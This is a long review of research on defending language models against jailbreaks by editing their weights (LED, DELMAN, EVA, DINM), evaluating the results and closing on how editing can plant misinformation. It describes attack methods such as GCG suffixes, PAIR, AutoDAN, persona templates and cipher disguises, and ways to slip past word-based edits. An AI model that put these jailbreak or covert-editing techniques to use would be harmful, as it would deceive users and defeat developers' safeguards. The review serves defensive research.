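SafeEdit tests an edited model with a fixed collection of attack prompts, but an attacker can also use software to search for a prompt that works on a particular model. Researchers have tested two editing methods, LED and DELMAN, against prompts found this way. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced LED, which retrains several whole layers. DELMAN, from Wang, Weng and colleagues, uses MEMIT's formula to tie individual harmful words to a refusal.

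### The attacks

Some attacks leave the harmful request as it is and add a suffix, a string of tokens that often looks like gibberish. GCG, the best-known method of this kind, uses a model's gradients to find a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. The search requires access to the model's weights, but a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another.

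Other attacks rewrite the prompt automatically. In PAIR, a second language model writes a prompt and repeatedly revises it based on the target model's answers. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful prompts.

The simplest attacks are templates, fixed texts that set up a role-play or a story and leave a blank for the request. GPTFuzzer uses a model to vary templates that people have written, and DeepInception puts the request inside an invented scene with several characters.

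A defence that stops one kind of attack may not stop others. On Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues tested a filter that rejects prompts with unusually high perplexity. It stopped every GCG attack, because the suffixes GCG adds to prompts look so unlike ordinary text, but it had no effect on the other four attacks they used.

Some attacks also stop working on newer models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 19 attacks on six models. A template that gives the model a persona worked for every harmful request on Vicuna, an older open model. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, no persona template worked for more than 1% of requests, while the same requests worked 5–7% of the time without a template. Templates that disguise the request as a different kind of task still worked, the best of them for 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.

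Those last two figures are based on up to 36 attempts per request, and the number of attempts strongly affects attack success rates (ASR). Without a jailbreak, Vicuna complied at least once with 58% of harmful requests when each was tried five times, and with 98% when each was tried eighty times. ASR figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### How LED edits a model

LED first finds the layers a model needs to refuse harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues gave each model such requests, removed a run of consecutive layers, and checked whether the model now complied. They repeated this with different runs and counted how often each layer belonged to a run whose removal undid the refusal. The layers with the highest counts, which they call safety layers, came early in the model. They chose layers 4–6 in Llama-2-7B and 2–6 in Mistral-7B.

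LED then identifies late layers that favour the harmful answer. It reads each layer's token scores with the logit lens and divides the harmful token's score by the highest score in that layer. If a layer gives "Sure" 0.4 and "Sorry" 0.6, the ratio is about 0.67. Layers with an average ratio above 0.5 become targets. The algorithm in the paper's appendix instead uses a rule based on refusal tokens, which would not target the layer in this example. For both models, the targets were layers 29–31.

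LED trains the safety layers and three middle layers (13–15) so that the token scores at every target layer favour a refusal, but it leaves the target layers' own weights unchanged. It uses 200 harmful requests paired with safe answers as training data. Zhao and colleagues cite Patil and colleagues' finding that edited models still contain the old information, and they don't try to delete harmful knowledge. Because it trains six or eight layers, LED is closer to fine-tuning than to ROME.

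The table shows the average ASR for five attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and DeepInception) and the score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended, multi-turn questions that another model marks out of ten.

| Defence | Mistral-7B: ASR | MT-Bench | Llama 2: ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 7.26 | 20.8% | 6.55 |
| Self-Reminder | 77.5% | – | 15.2% | – |
| Paraphrasing each prompt | 71.9% | 6.71 | 3.0% | 5.81 |
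| LoRA fine-tuning on the same data | 47.6% | – | 9.1% | – |
| Model checks its own answer | 23.8% | – | 4.3% | – |
| SafeDecoding | 15.8% | 6.89 | 1.2% | 5.99 |
| LED | 11.3% | 7.08 | 0.4% | 6.48 |

LED had the lowest average attack success rate on both models and lowered MT-Bench scores only slightly. The next best defence, SafeDecoding, uses a fine-tuned version of the model to adjust the probability of each token during generation. LED also did much better than LoRA fine-tuning on the same 200 examples, though Zhao and colleagues found that more data narrowed the gap.

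The evidence that the safety layers are special is weaker. On Mistral, editing only layer 4 lowered the average attack success rate for four of the attacks from 96% to 21%. Editing only layer 13, which isn't a safety layer, lowered it to 25%, while editing only layer 26 left it at 87%. An edit to layer 26 can affect the targets only through the few layers after it, so an edit's distance from the targets may matter more than whether it changes a safety layer.

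In DINM's results on another version of Mistral, however, editing the last layer worked best. The best layer to edit seems to depend on the training method, so neither result shows where a model stores its harmful knowledge. Zhao and colleagues list the location as an open question.

They included the middle layers to limit over-refusal. Editing layers 2–9 instead lowered the average ASR for the four attacks to 8.6%, but MT-Bench fell to 6.64 because the model became too sensitive to harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. Their chosen combination had an ASR of 11.5% on those attacks and an MT-Bench score of 7.08. They didn't measure over-refusal directly.

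### How DELMAN ties a word to a refusal

DELMAN takes four steps.

1. GPT-4 reads 200 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench and picks out the word or phrase that makes each one harmful, such as "bomb".
2. GPT-4 writes five sentences containing the term. DELMAN runs the model on them and averages the activity entering W at the term. This average is the key, k\*.
3. DELMAN searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model refuse when it replaces the layer's output at the term.
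4. It writes all the pairs of keys and values into layers 7 and 8 with MEMIT's formula.

The search in the third step lowers this loss:

loss = −log p(refusal | harmful request) + 0.0625 × KL(p_edited ‖ p_original)

The KL term measures how much the model's response to "What is [term]?" changes. The same v\* has to work in both prompts, so whether the model refuses must depend on how the later layers process the surrounding words.

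The penalty is light. A KL divergence of 1, which is a large change, adds only 0.0625 to the loss, and raising the probability of the refusal from 50% to about 53% would offset that. The penalty also covers only one wording, so it doesn't directly protect a student who asks how bombs changed the course of a war.

Wang and colleagues present the update as a problem with an exact constraint, Wk\* = v\*, as in ROME, but they use MEMIT's formula, which moves the layer's output only part of the way to v\*. *EVA*, a later paper from the same group, calls the exact constraint an ideal that the method meets only approximately. The finished edit is therefore weaker than the one tested during the search for v\*, which checks the model's behaviour with v\* fully in place.

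### What DELMAN achieves

Wang and colleagues tested DELMAN against three jailbreak attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, using harmful requests from HarmBench and three other collections. The attack success rate (ASR) in this table is the average over all twelve combinations of attack and collection.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B: ASR | MT-Bench | Llama-2-7B: ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 6.77 | 23.2% | 6.89 |
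| LoRA fine-tuning | 23.2% | 5.64 | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7% | 6.61 | 1.2% | 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 2.6% | 5.80 |
| DELMAN | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.1% | 6.31 |

On Vicuna, DELMAN stopped most attacks without lowering the MT-Bench score. Its average attack success rate was only slightly lower than LED's, and most of the difference comes from one of the twelve combinations, in which LED let through 34% of attacks and DELMAN 17%. Without that combination, the averages would be 6.5% for LED and 5.8% for DELMAN.

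On Llama 2, DELMAN stopped almost every attack but lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.58 points. Scores on most of the paper's seven narrower tests changed little. The GSM8K result should be set aside because it can't be accuracy as usually measured. The paper reports 98% for Vicuna, about twice what the newer Llama-3-8B scored in Ashuach and colleagues' experiments.

Basing the edit on the harmful term adds little protection against GCG attacks. Its main benefit is that the edit interferes less with other questions. In a control experiment on Llama 2, Wang and colleagues used an ordinary word, the third from the end of each request, in place of the harmful term. GCG's success rate was still only 1–3% on the four collections, compared with 0–1% for the real edit and 39–46% for the unedited model. But the control edit lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.09.

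*EVA*, which extends DELMAN to models that take images as input, has a more extreme example of why a low ASR means little unless the model can still answer ordinary questions. Its method edits the model at one harmful word and at the part of the image that receives the most attention from that word. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered ASR on a set of harmful images from 51% to zero and only reduced the score on a general test from 56.9 to 55.5. Using a random part of the image instead also lowered ASR to zero, but the general score fell to 10.4.

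### Transfer and repeated edits

Editing Llama 2 to resist one category of harmful request often protected it against others. Wang and colleagues edited the model using requests from only one of HarmBench's six categories, then attacked it with requests from all six. An edit based on chemical and biological harms, for example, also reduced successful attacks involving misinformation.

They attribute this to similarity between the keys, because the keys for harmful terms from different categories and collections overlapped considerably in a two-dimensional plot. This is plausible, since MEMIT's formula also changes the output for keys that overlap with the edited one. But reducing thousands of dimensions to two can make distinct keys look alike. A general increase in refusals would also transfer between categories, as it may have done with DINM, and Wang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal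 with prompts like those in XSTest.

Developers would need to add edits as new attacks appear. Wang and colleagues tested two sequences of four edits on Llama 2, with a different category for each edit in a sequence, and report that later edits did not undo earlier ones.

| Edits to Llama 2 | MT-Bench | GCG success on the four collections |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 requests at once | 6.31 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% |
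| Four edits, first sequence | 6.35 | 3%, 0%, 10%, 0% |
| Four edits, second sequence | 6.64 | 4%, 5%, 6%, 0% |

The sequences of edits let slightly more attacks succeed but lowered MT-Bench scores less. Four edits is a short test for a method meant for continual use, especially since accumulated DINM edits can interfere with one another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer sequences need study.

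### Does LED damage the model?

LED's reported effect on MT-Bench scores differs greatly between the two papers. Zhao and colleagues report that it lowered the score by 0.18 points on Mistral and 0.07 on Llama 2, while Wang and colleagues report that it lowered Vicuna's score by 3.07 points, from 6.77 to 3.70.

The results don't directly contradict each other, because Zhao and colleagues did not test LED's defence on Vicuna. Wang and colleagues therefore had to choose their own settings for that model. They also rebuilt LED from its description in the LED paper because, they say, no official code was available, although the paper links to a repository. They trained it on different data, requests from HarmBench with refusals written by GPT-4.

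Llama 2 provides a closer comparison, since both groups edited the same six layers. Its score fell by 0.07 points in one paper and 1.09 in the other. The unedited model also scored differently (6.55 and 6.89), so the two tests were not identical. *EVA* later reported falls of 0.50 to 0.95 points on Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The large drop on Vicuna may therefore come from unsuitable settings, but LED probably does more harm than its inventors found. All the unfavourable results come from researchers with a competing method, so an independent group would have to settle the question.

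Vicuna's scores on narrower tests hardly changed after LED. Its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions, for instance, fell only from 77.7% to 76.0%. These tests require short answers, whereas MT-Bench requires longer ones over several turns. DINM similarly caused damage that its trivia scores did not show.

### Requests that avoid the harmful word

DELMAN depends on the attacker using a word that resembles one of the edited terms. *EVA* argues that every jailbreak refers to a harmful concept "implicitly or explicitly". But an edit's key has to correspond to a token, and there may be no single word at which the edit takes effect if someone describes a weapon by its purpose without naming it, or spreads a request over several messages.

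The attacks in DELMAN's evaluation don't test this weakness much. GCG adds a suffix to the original request, so the harmful term is still there, and AutoDAN also builds its prompts around the original request. PAIR can reword the request, and it succeeded in 5–11% of cases on the edited Vicuna, so DELMAN resists some rewording. The overlap between keys may help, since a synonym could produce a key close to the edited one.

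Encoded or translated requests would be a harder test, and they are a realistic threat. In *TERM* (2026), an undefended Llama 3.1 resisted none of the attacks that hid the request in a cipher. The most successful attacks in Luo and Han's study on newer models also disguise the request. Neither DELMAN nor *EVA* includes results for ciphers or translations. LED doesn't rely on particular words, but none of the five attacks it was tested against used a cipher or translation.

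### Attacks aimed at the edited model

An attacker who has the edited model can rerun the search on it. Zhao and colleagues warn that such adaptive attacks may defeat other defences, but they don't say whether they regenerated their own attacks after editing with LED.

*EVA* does report this test. The text-only version of its method has the same scores as DELMAN on Vicuna and Llama 2, so it appears to be the same edit. The researchers first used attack prompts made for the unedited models, then ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR again on the edited ones with the same settings. These are the average success rates. (The DELMAN paper gives the edited Vicuna's rate as 6.7%.)

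| Model | Unedited | Edited, original attacks | Edited, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Most of the protection survived, but on Qwen2.5 the new attacks succeeded about nine times as often as the old ones, so the original figure of 1.2% was far too favourable. For one of the four collections of requests, AutoDAN's success rate on the edited Qwen2.5 rose from zero to 23%.

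These attacks adapt to the model but not to the defence. The researchers didn't design an attack that avoids harmful words, which someone who had read the DELMAN paper would probably try first. An attacker with the weights also has options other than prompts, such as retraining the model.

### How editing compares with other defences

Editing has two practical advantages over most alternatives. The edited model runs as fast as the original, and any copy of its weights includes the protection. *EVA* reports that editing Vicuna took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 6.2 hours for LED.

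Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, shares both advantages. In *EVA*'s tests it took an hour and had almost the same average ASR on Vicuna, 7.3%, but it lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.25. The difference in MT-Bench scores is therefore a better argument for the edit than the two shared advantages, although the researchers were testing their own method.

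Filters are easier to add than edits because they don't require access to the weights. Luo and Han tested 15 defences that filter inputs, filter outputs or change the prompt. They measured how much each defence reduced the success rate of attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, counting an attack as successful if any attempt within a fixed limit worked. A single filter reduced the rate by 16–80%, while changes to the prompt, such as a reminder to answer safely, reduced it by only 2–18%.

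Combinations did much better. Two small filters together cut ASR by 86.7%, and the strongest combination, five filters and a safety reminder, cut it by 97.4%. But those five filters have 43 billion parameters in total, several times as many as the models in the editing studies, and they added about two seconds to each answer. On GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the five-filter combination also rejected about 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 1.2% for the two-filter combination.

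DELMAN's fall from 82.1% to 6.7% on Vicuna is a similar cut, at 92%, but these figures don't show which approach is stronger because Luo and Han used different attacks and allowed up to 80 attempts per request. A developer can also use both approaches. Zhao and colleagues found that a Mistral model edited with LED was better than the original at judging whether an answer was harmful, so an edit might also improve a model's checks on its own output.

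Run-time interventions change how the model processes a prompt or chooses its words, without changing its weights. In *TERM*'s comparison, Llama 3.1 withstood 38% of attacks without a defence. With ROSE, which changes how the model chooses each token, it withstood 80%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.6% to 9.5%. With Jailbreak Antidote, which adjusts the hidden states, Llama 3.1 withstood 77% of attacks, but another model improved only from 30% to 42%.

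Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, tested skipping layers as a defence. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to recognise jailbreak prompts from the model's internal states. When the model processes a new prompt, it skips any layer whose classifier gives a probability above 0.7 that the prompt is a jailbreak. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed, so that existing refusals would not affect the result.

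This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. But Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent answers to jailbreaks as successes, so the model may simply have broken down in some of the 78 cases. They also don't report how many of the jailbreak prompts worked before the intervention, and they didn't include GCG or PAIR. Skipping layers made their model stop complying, whereas Zhao and colleagues made models comply by removing layers in their work on LED, so taking out layers can evidently disrupt either refusal or compliance.

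*SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge a defence by how much it adds to a model's existing safety training. By that standard, an attack success rate near zero on Llama 2 is less impressive than it looks, because PAIR succeeded only 0–4% of the time on the unedited model in DELMAN's tests.

Mia and colleagues also tested defences on agents, systems in which a model plans, uses tools and keeps a memory over many steps. They found that an agent's final answer could be safe even when its planning or tool use was not, which a filter on the final answer would miss. An edit might have an advantage here because it affects every step at which the agent calls the model, without adding delay. But LED and DELMAN have only been tested on chat prompts, and an agent can do something harmful without writing a word that DELMAN would detect.

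### Evidence from deployed models

The evidence for these edits comes from laboratory tests on open models, nearly all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the studies reports a company using LED, DELMAN or *EVA* to protect a product. Wang and colleagues had not tested DELMAN on models of around 70 billion parameters or on specialised models, such as medical or legal ones. They recommend it as part of a wider system with moderation and human oversight.

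Luo and Han left out defences that require access to the weights because most people who build products on a model can't change its weights. A company that trains its own models can edit their weights, and could do so without announcing it. It isn't known whether any company does.

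## Do the safety gains hold up under stricter tests?

DINM's defence success rate of about 96% was measured with a classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Dong and colleagues retested DINM with stricter scoring, alongside FT-M, which also trains a single layer. They edited six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. They use "detoxification" to mean getting a model to refuse harmful requests.

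### A broken model can count as safe

Dong and colleagues give an example of what they call pseudo-detoxification. The user tells the model to be a happy assistant and asks how to hack a cash machine. A safe model apologises and explains why it won't help. An edited model may instead answer "Car. Car. Car. Car." A classifier marks that answer as safe because nothing in it is harmful.

To catch repetitive answers, they wrote a simple detector. It flags an answer if a single token dominates it, repeated short sequences cover much of it, or it ends in a loop of nearly identical tokens. They set it to catch only extreme cases. Their main measure, the number of failures, counts both unsafe and repetitive answers.

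The two scoring methods can give very different results. Suppose an edited model answers 50 attacks with 5 harmful answers, 30 strings of repeated words and 15 proper refusals. The classifier would count only the harmful answers as failures, giving a defence success rate of 90%. If the repeated words also count as failures, the rate is 30%.

Even the failure count is lenient. Gibberish that doesn't repeat itself can pass, and over-refusal doesn't count against a model.

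### Stronger edits cause more repetition

The first test used 50 cases from SafeEdit. Dong and colleagues tried five learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.001, and between 1 and 15 editing steps. Higher learning rates and more steps generally produced fewer unsafe answers but more repetition. On Mistral-7B, DINM removed almost all the unsafe answers at high learning rates, but the model's output became highly repetitive. At low rates, unsafe answers declined gradually and levelled off after only a small drop.

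With a learning rate of 0.0005 and ten steps, DINM largely eliminated unsafe answers, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then wrote almost nothing except repeated text. Only Qwen2-7B showed no noticeable repetition after DINM, though it did repeat itself when edited with FT-M.

This comparison understates how well DINM can perform. When Dong and colleagues later chose the settings with the fewest failures for each model, they picked a learning rate of 0.00005 for all three models that had collapsed, a tenth of the rate used here. The collapse is still good evidence that a safety classifier can miss a ruined model.

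The best settings also varied widely between models. For DINM, they ranged from 2 steps at 0.00005 for Mistral-7B to 13 steps at 0.0005 for both Qwen models. A developer would have to search again for each new model, and the results might not hold on other questions. In a later English test with different questions, the edited models' results differed from those seen during the search, which Dong and colleagues take as further evidence that the method is fragile.

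### Ten edits in one model

SafeEdit tests one edit at a time and restores the model before the next, but a developer would want to keep the edits. For the second test, Dong and colleagues therefore used DINM to edit the same model for ten unsafe cases, one after another. After each edit they tested the model on all ten cases, so failures should have fallen as the edits accumulated.

Unsafe answers fell steadily only for Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive. Ministral-8B kept writing normally but gave more unsafe answers, apparently because the edits interfered with one another. On Qwen2-7B, the early edits also made the model safer on cases it had not yet been edited for, but its results worsened after more than eight edits.

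Dong and colleagues used only one random order of edits. They argue that a robust method should work in any order, so a single failure is enough to show a problem. That argument is fair for the five models that failed, but Llama2-7B might also have failed with the same cases in another order. They also chose the settings using single edits, and gentler edits might work better in sequence. They did not test DELMAN, which held up over four consecutive edits to Llama 2.

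### Edits in nine languages

Earlier research found that harmful requests are more likely to succeed when translated into a language with little training text. For the third test, Dong and colleagues took 60 cases from SafeEdit and 40 from LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate the cases from English into Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese.

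When the models were edited and tested in the same language, only Qwen2-7B with DINM was consistently effective. DINM worked much less well on the other models, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral-8B less safe in some languages. FT-M was generally weaker. When the models were edited in English and tested in the other languages, most of the protection did not carry over. Qwen2-7B with DINM was again the main exception.

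Two people checked some of Qwen2-7B's answers by hand. The table shows how many of 100 answers they judged unsafe.

| Language of the edit | Language of the test | Unedited | DINM | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 88 | 3 | 29 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 90 | 3 | 82 |
| English | Chinese | 90 | 2 | 41 |

With FT-M, editing in English more than halved the number of unsafe answers in Chinese, while editing in Chinese barely helped. This doesn't fit the idea that edits work only in their own language. FT-M may learn poorly from the Chinese examples. The counts also leave out repetition, so some of FT-M's apparent improvement may be pseudo-detoxification.

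The translated attacks may also be weaker than the originals. In the example Dong and colleagues print, the English attack ends with the unfinished sentence "Step 1, I will", which prompts the model to complete it. The French and Spanish versions end with "I will do it", which is already complete. GPT-4o checked the translations and found no grammatical errors, but a grammatical translation can still omit the wording that makes an attack work.

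### Which findings are solid

The samples are small. With 7 unsafe answers in 100, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. In the test of accumulated edits, one answer changes the result by ten percentage points.

Dong and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the safety judge, partly because two other models often refused to assess harmful text. It agreed with the human annotators on at least 95% of answers. But the annotators saw only English and Chinese answers from Qwen2-7B, the model that produced the least broken text. Nobody checked the judge in Bengali or Hindi, so errors in translation or scoring may explain part of the poor results in those languages. They also report no human check of the repetition detector.

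The main finding doesn't depend on any of this. Three models write almost nothing but repeated text and still get good safety scores, so those scores can't be trusted without checking the answers. It also seems safe to conclude that DINM's results depend heavily on the model and settings, and that the effects of its edits don't reliably accumulate. The ranking of languages is much less certain, and it is unclear why Qwen2-7B does so well.

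These conclusions cover only DINM and FT-M. Dong and colleagues left out MEND and Ext-Sub because both would have needed large amounts of multilingual training data, and they did not test LED, DELMAN, ToxEdit or ProFS. Models that kept high MT-Bench scores after editing with DELMAN or LED are unlikely to have collapsed completely, but those scores don't measure how the models respond to harmful requests in Hindi.

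### Many edits can wear a model down

Editing can damage a model's general abilities, and repetition is an extreme form of this problem. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL and two early Llama models with four methods, then tested them on eight tasks, including school mathematics, dialogue and summarising. Scores fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. With KN, an early method that adds word vectors to selected neurons, a single edit brought every score close to zero. To reduce the damage, they proposed RECT, which keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights.

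AlphaEdit is designed to prevent this damage by confining edits to directions that existing keys don't use. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) show in *BetaEdit* that this protection is incomplete because, in practice, existing keys usually use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore has to use directions that are only nearly unused.

Suppose a protected key has a component of 0.01 along a "free" direction, and an edit changes the layer's output by 1 for each unit along that direction. That edit moves the protected output by only 0.01, but a thousand edits that shift it the same way move it by 10. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit often disturbed the protected outputs more than MEMIT did across 2,000 edits to Llama 3.

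Liu and colleagues' own method, BetaEdit, restores MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old keys, adds the keys from earlier edits to the protected set, and recalculates the free directions every 1,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the new answer became the model's top choice. The team made the edits one at a time, and their versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit also take earlier edits into account.

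| Method | Llama 3: 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | GPT-J: 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

AlphaEdit's zero scores on Llama 3 help explain why Suresh and Hariharan measured about 49% success after 5,000 edits. Their test only checks which of two answers the model rates as more probable, so a ruined model gets about half right by chance. GPT-J scored 48% at 5,000 edits in their easier test but 95.9% in the other study's harder one, which makes it more likely that the dip Suresh and Hariharan found was an artefact.

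Llama 3's other abilities declined too. In Suresh and Hariharan's experiments, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J's scores fell much less, but its MMLU score was already low. Liu and colleagues put it at about 25%, roughly the result of guessing among four options.

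A developer is unlikely to need 10,000 safety edits, but these limits apply to facts, where each edit has its own subject. Liu and colleagues also tried tying edits to the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", so the keys of many edits overlap. Success on Llama 3 was then 54.7% after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% when they used the subject, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits.

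This is a concern for safety edits, which often have no subject. DELMAN uses the harmful word in place of a subject, which should help. But Liu and colleagues also expect problems when several edits share a subject, and this could affect DELMAN because many different harmful requests contain the same word, such as "bomb".

Refusals also tend to be longer than the facts these methods were built for. In *DynEdit*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested edits whose target was a long free-form answer. They used BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the model's wording matches the intended answer. On one set of questions, Llama 3 scored 20.1 before editing and 21.4 after AlphaEdit. It scored 91.6 after the DynEdit method, which edits at several points along the answer and concentrates on the words the model predicts with the least confidence. AlphaEdit may do better with refusals, because a stock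 apology is more predictable than these answers.

Methods designed for long answers can still damage a model as edits accumulate. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested one of them, AnyEdit, on Qwen2.5-7B. After 100 edits, the model scored close to zero on three basic language tasks, and it did no better when edited with RECT. The paper's own method kept the scores near their original level after 500 edits.

*MedKIT* (2026) measured a wider range of abilities in five models. AlphaEdit and MEMIT caused the largest losses outside the subject of the edits. These losses affected factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, formatting and multi-turn conversation. GRACE and WISE, which leave the original weights unchanged, did comparatively little harm.

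### Do edits survive fine-tuning?

A company that downloads an edited model may fine-tune it, for instance on customer service conversations. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested how fine-tuning affects factual edits in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on unrelated commonsense questions.

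| Model and method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA weakened the edits in every row of the table. Fine-tuning all the weights removed most of the edits from Llama 2 but hardly affected those in GPT-J. AlphaEdit's edits faded more than MEMIT's, as Cheng and colleagues emphasise, but AlphaEdit started with more successful edits, and its success rate after LoRA was still at least as high as MEMIT's in all three models.

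They suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because ordinary text doesn't use the directions that store them, so fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without penalty. This is doubtful for plain gradient descent, where each training example changes W only along its own key. If the new text's keys have no component in those directions, training on it shouldn't change how W responds to them. Fine-tuning may instead alter earlier layers, so that the subject's name no longer produces the key the edit was built for.

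Cheng and colleagues also report that training only the edited layers removes more edits than training every layer. For Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, they give a success rate of 57.8% after training only the edited layers and 90.6% after training every layer. But in the paper's main results, 90.6% is the figure for GPT2-XL, and the comparable figure for Llama 2 is 56.9%. If the researchers copied the wrong number, the two treatments removed about the same share of edits.

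Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well a model retains edited facts and facts from its original training. They edited facts that GPT-2 XL knew well, then fine-tuned it on four kinds of data. Throughout, the model retained about 80% of the original facts they tested, but it generally forgot more of the edited ones. When they fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of the model's 48, it retained the edited facts as well as the original ones.

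Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that edit success on Llama 2 still fell to 60.3% when training left the edited layers untouched. A plausible reason is that Wen and Zhang trained only layers well after the edit, which leaves the key unchanged. Training layers before the edit can change the key even if the edited matrix stays the same.

When an edit is lost, the model doesn't always return to its original answer. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to say that a man named Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning, the model said London. This would be reassuring for a privacy edit, since losing the dummy address might not restore the real one. It would be less reassuring for an edit that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because any answer that complies could do harm.

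Neither study tested safety edits. DINM and DELMAN also change the MLP matrices of one or two layers, so later fine-tuning may well weaken their edits, but these experiments don't show by how much.

### What a convincing evaluation would report

A convincing test of a safety edit would report at least these measurements:

1. Separate counts of coherent refusals, harmful answers and broken text, with people checking a sample from every model and language. The test would need several hundred attacks, because even zero harmful answers in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.
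2. The average and worst results over several editing examples and several orders of edits. The researchers should choose the settings on different questions from those used for the final scores.
3. The share of harmless requests that the model refuses, including ones that sound alarming, and the quality of its longer answers.
4. General abilities at regular points in a series of edits, as *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) recommends. That paper uses classification tasks and MMLU, which need only short answers. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adds tests of mathematics and of following instructions, which are more likely to expose a model that can no longer write properly.
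5. Safety scores after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, both with LoRA and with all the weights, alongside an unedited model fine-tuned in the same way. Without that comparison, it would be hard to tell a lost edit from a general weakening of the model's refusals.
6. Results for new attacks generated against the edited model, in several languages. If the edit is meant to delete information, the evaluation also needs extraction attempts with many guesses.

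## How could the same methods be misused?

DELMAN uses MEMIT's formula to make a model refuse when a prompt contains a harmful word, but the same formula with a different target can make a model repeat a false claim. Youssef and colleagues argue that this makes editing a serious safety risk.

Knowledge editing suits attackers. Free software libraries include working examples, so an attacker needs little programming skill. Most methods need one example per fact, whereas Youssef and colleagues say LoRA needs hundreds of examples and full fine-tuning needs thousands. Editing is also effective. In GPT-2 XL, 99.8% of ROME's zsRE edits succeeded and 88.1% carried over to rephrased questions. Edits are hard to notice because the model runs at the same speed and answers most other questions as before.

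The second premise is that researchers have already demonstrated harmful uses. The third is that anyone can download a model from a platform such as Hugging Face, alter it and upload the result, and nobody checks that the uploaded model came from the training its publisher describes. Youssef and colleagues imagine a model that summarises news better than the original, as advertised, but also contains a planted political falsehood.

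The fourth premise is that few people are looking for such edits. A user who spots a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake. In February 2025, Youssef and colleagues found that most regulation dealt with a model's training and data. The EU's AI Act was an exception because it requires measures against deliberate alteration.

The claim that editing takes fewer resources than fine-tuning is weaker than it looks. Teaching a model a new task with LoRA may take hundreds of examples, but an attacker who wants to plant one fact can fine-tune a single layer on that fact, as FT-L and FT-M do. How hard edits are to notice depends on what people test.

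### Planted misinformation and bias

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, planted false claims in five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some claims contradicted common knowledge, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others were specialist claims in fields such as medicine and geology. The researchers compared ROME, fine-tuning one layer, and putting the claim in the prompt.

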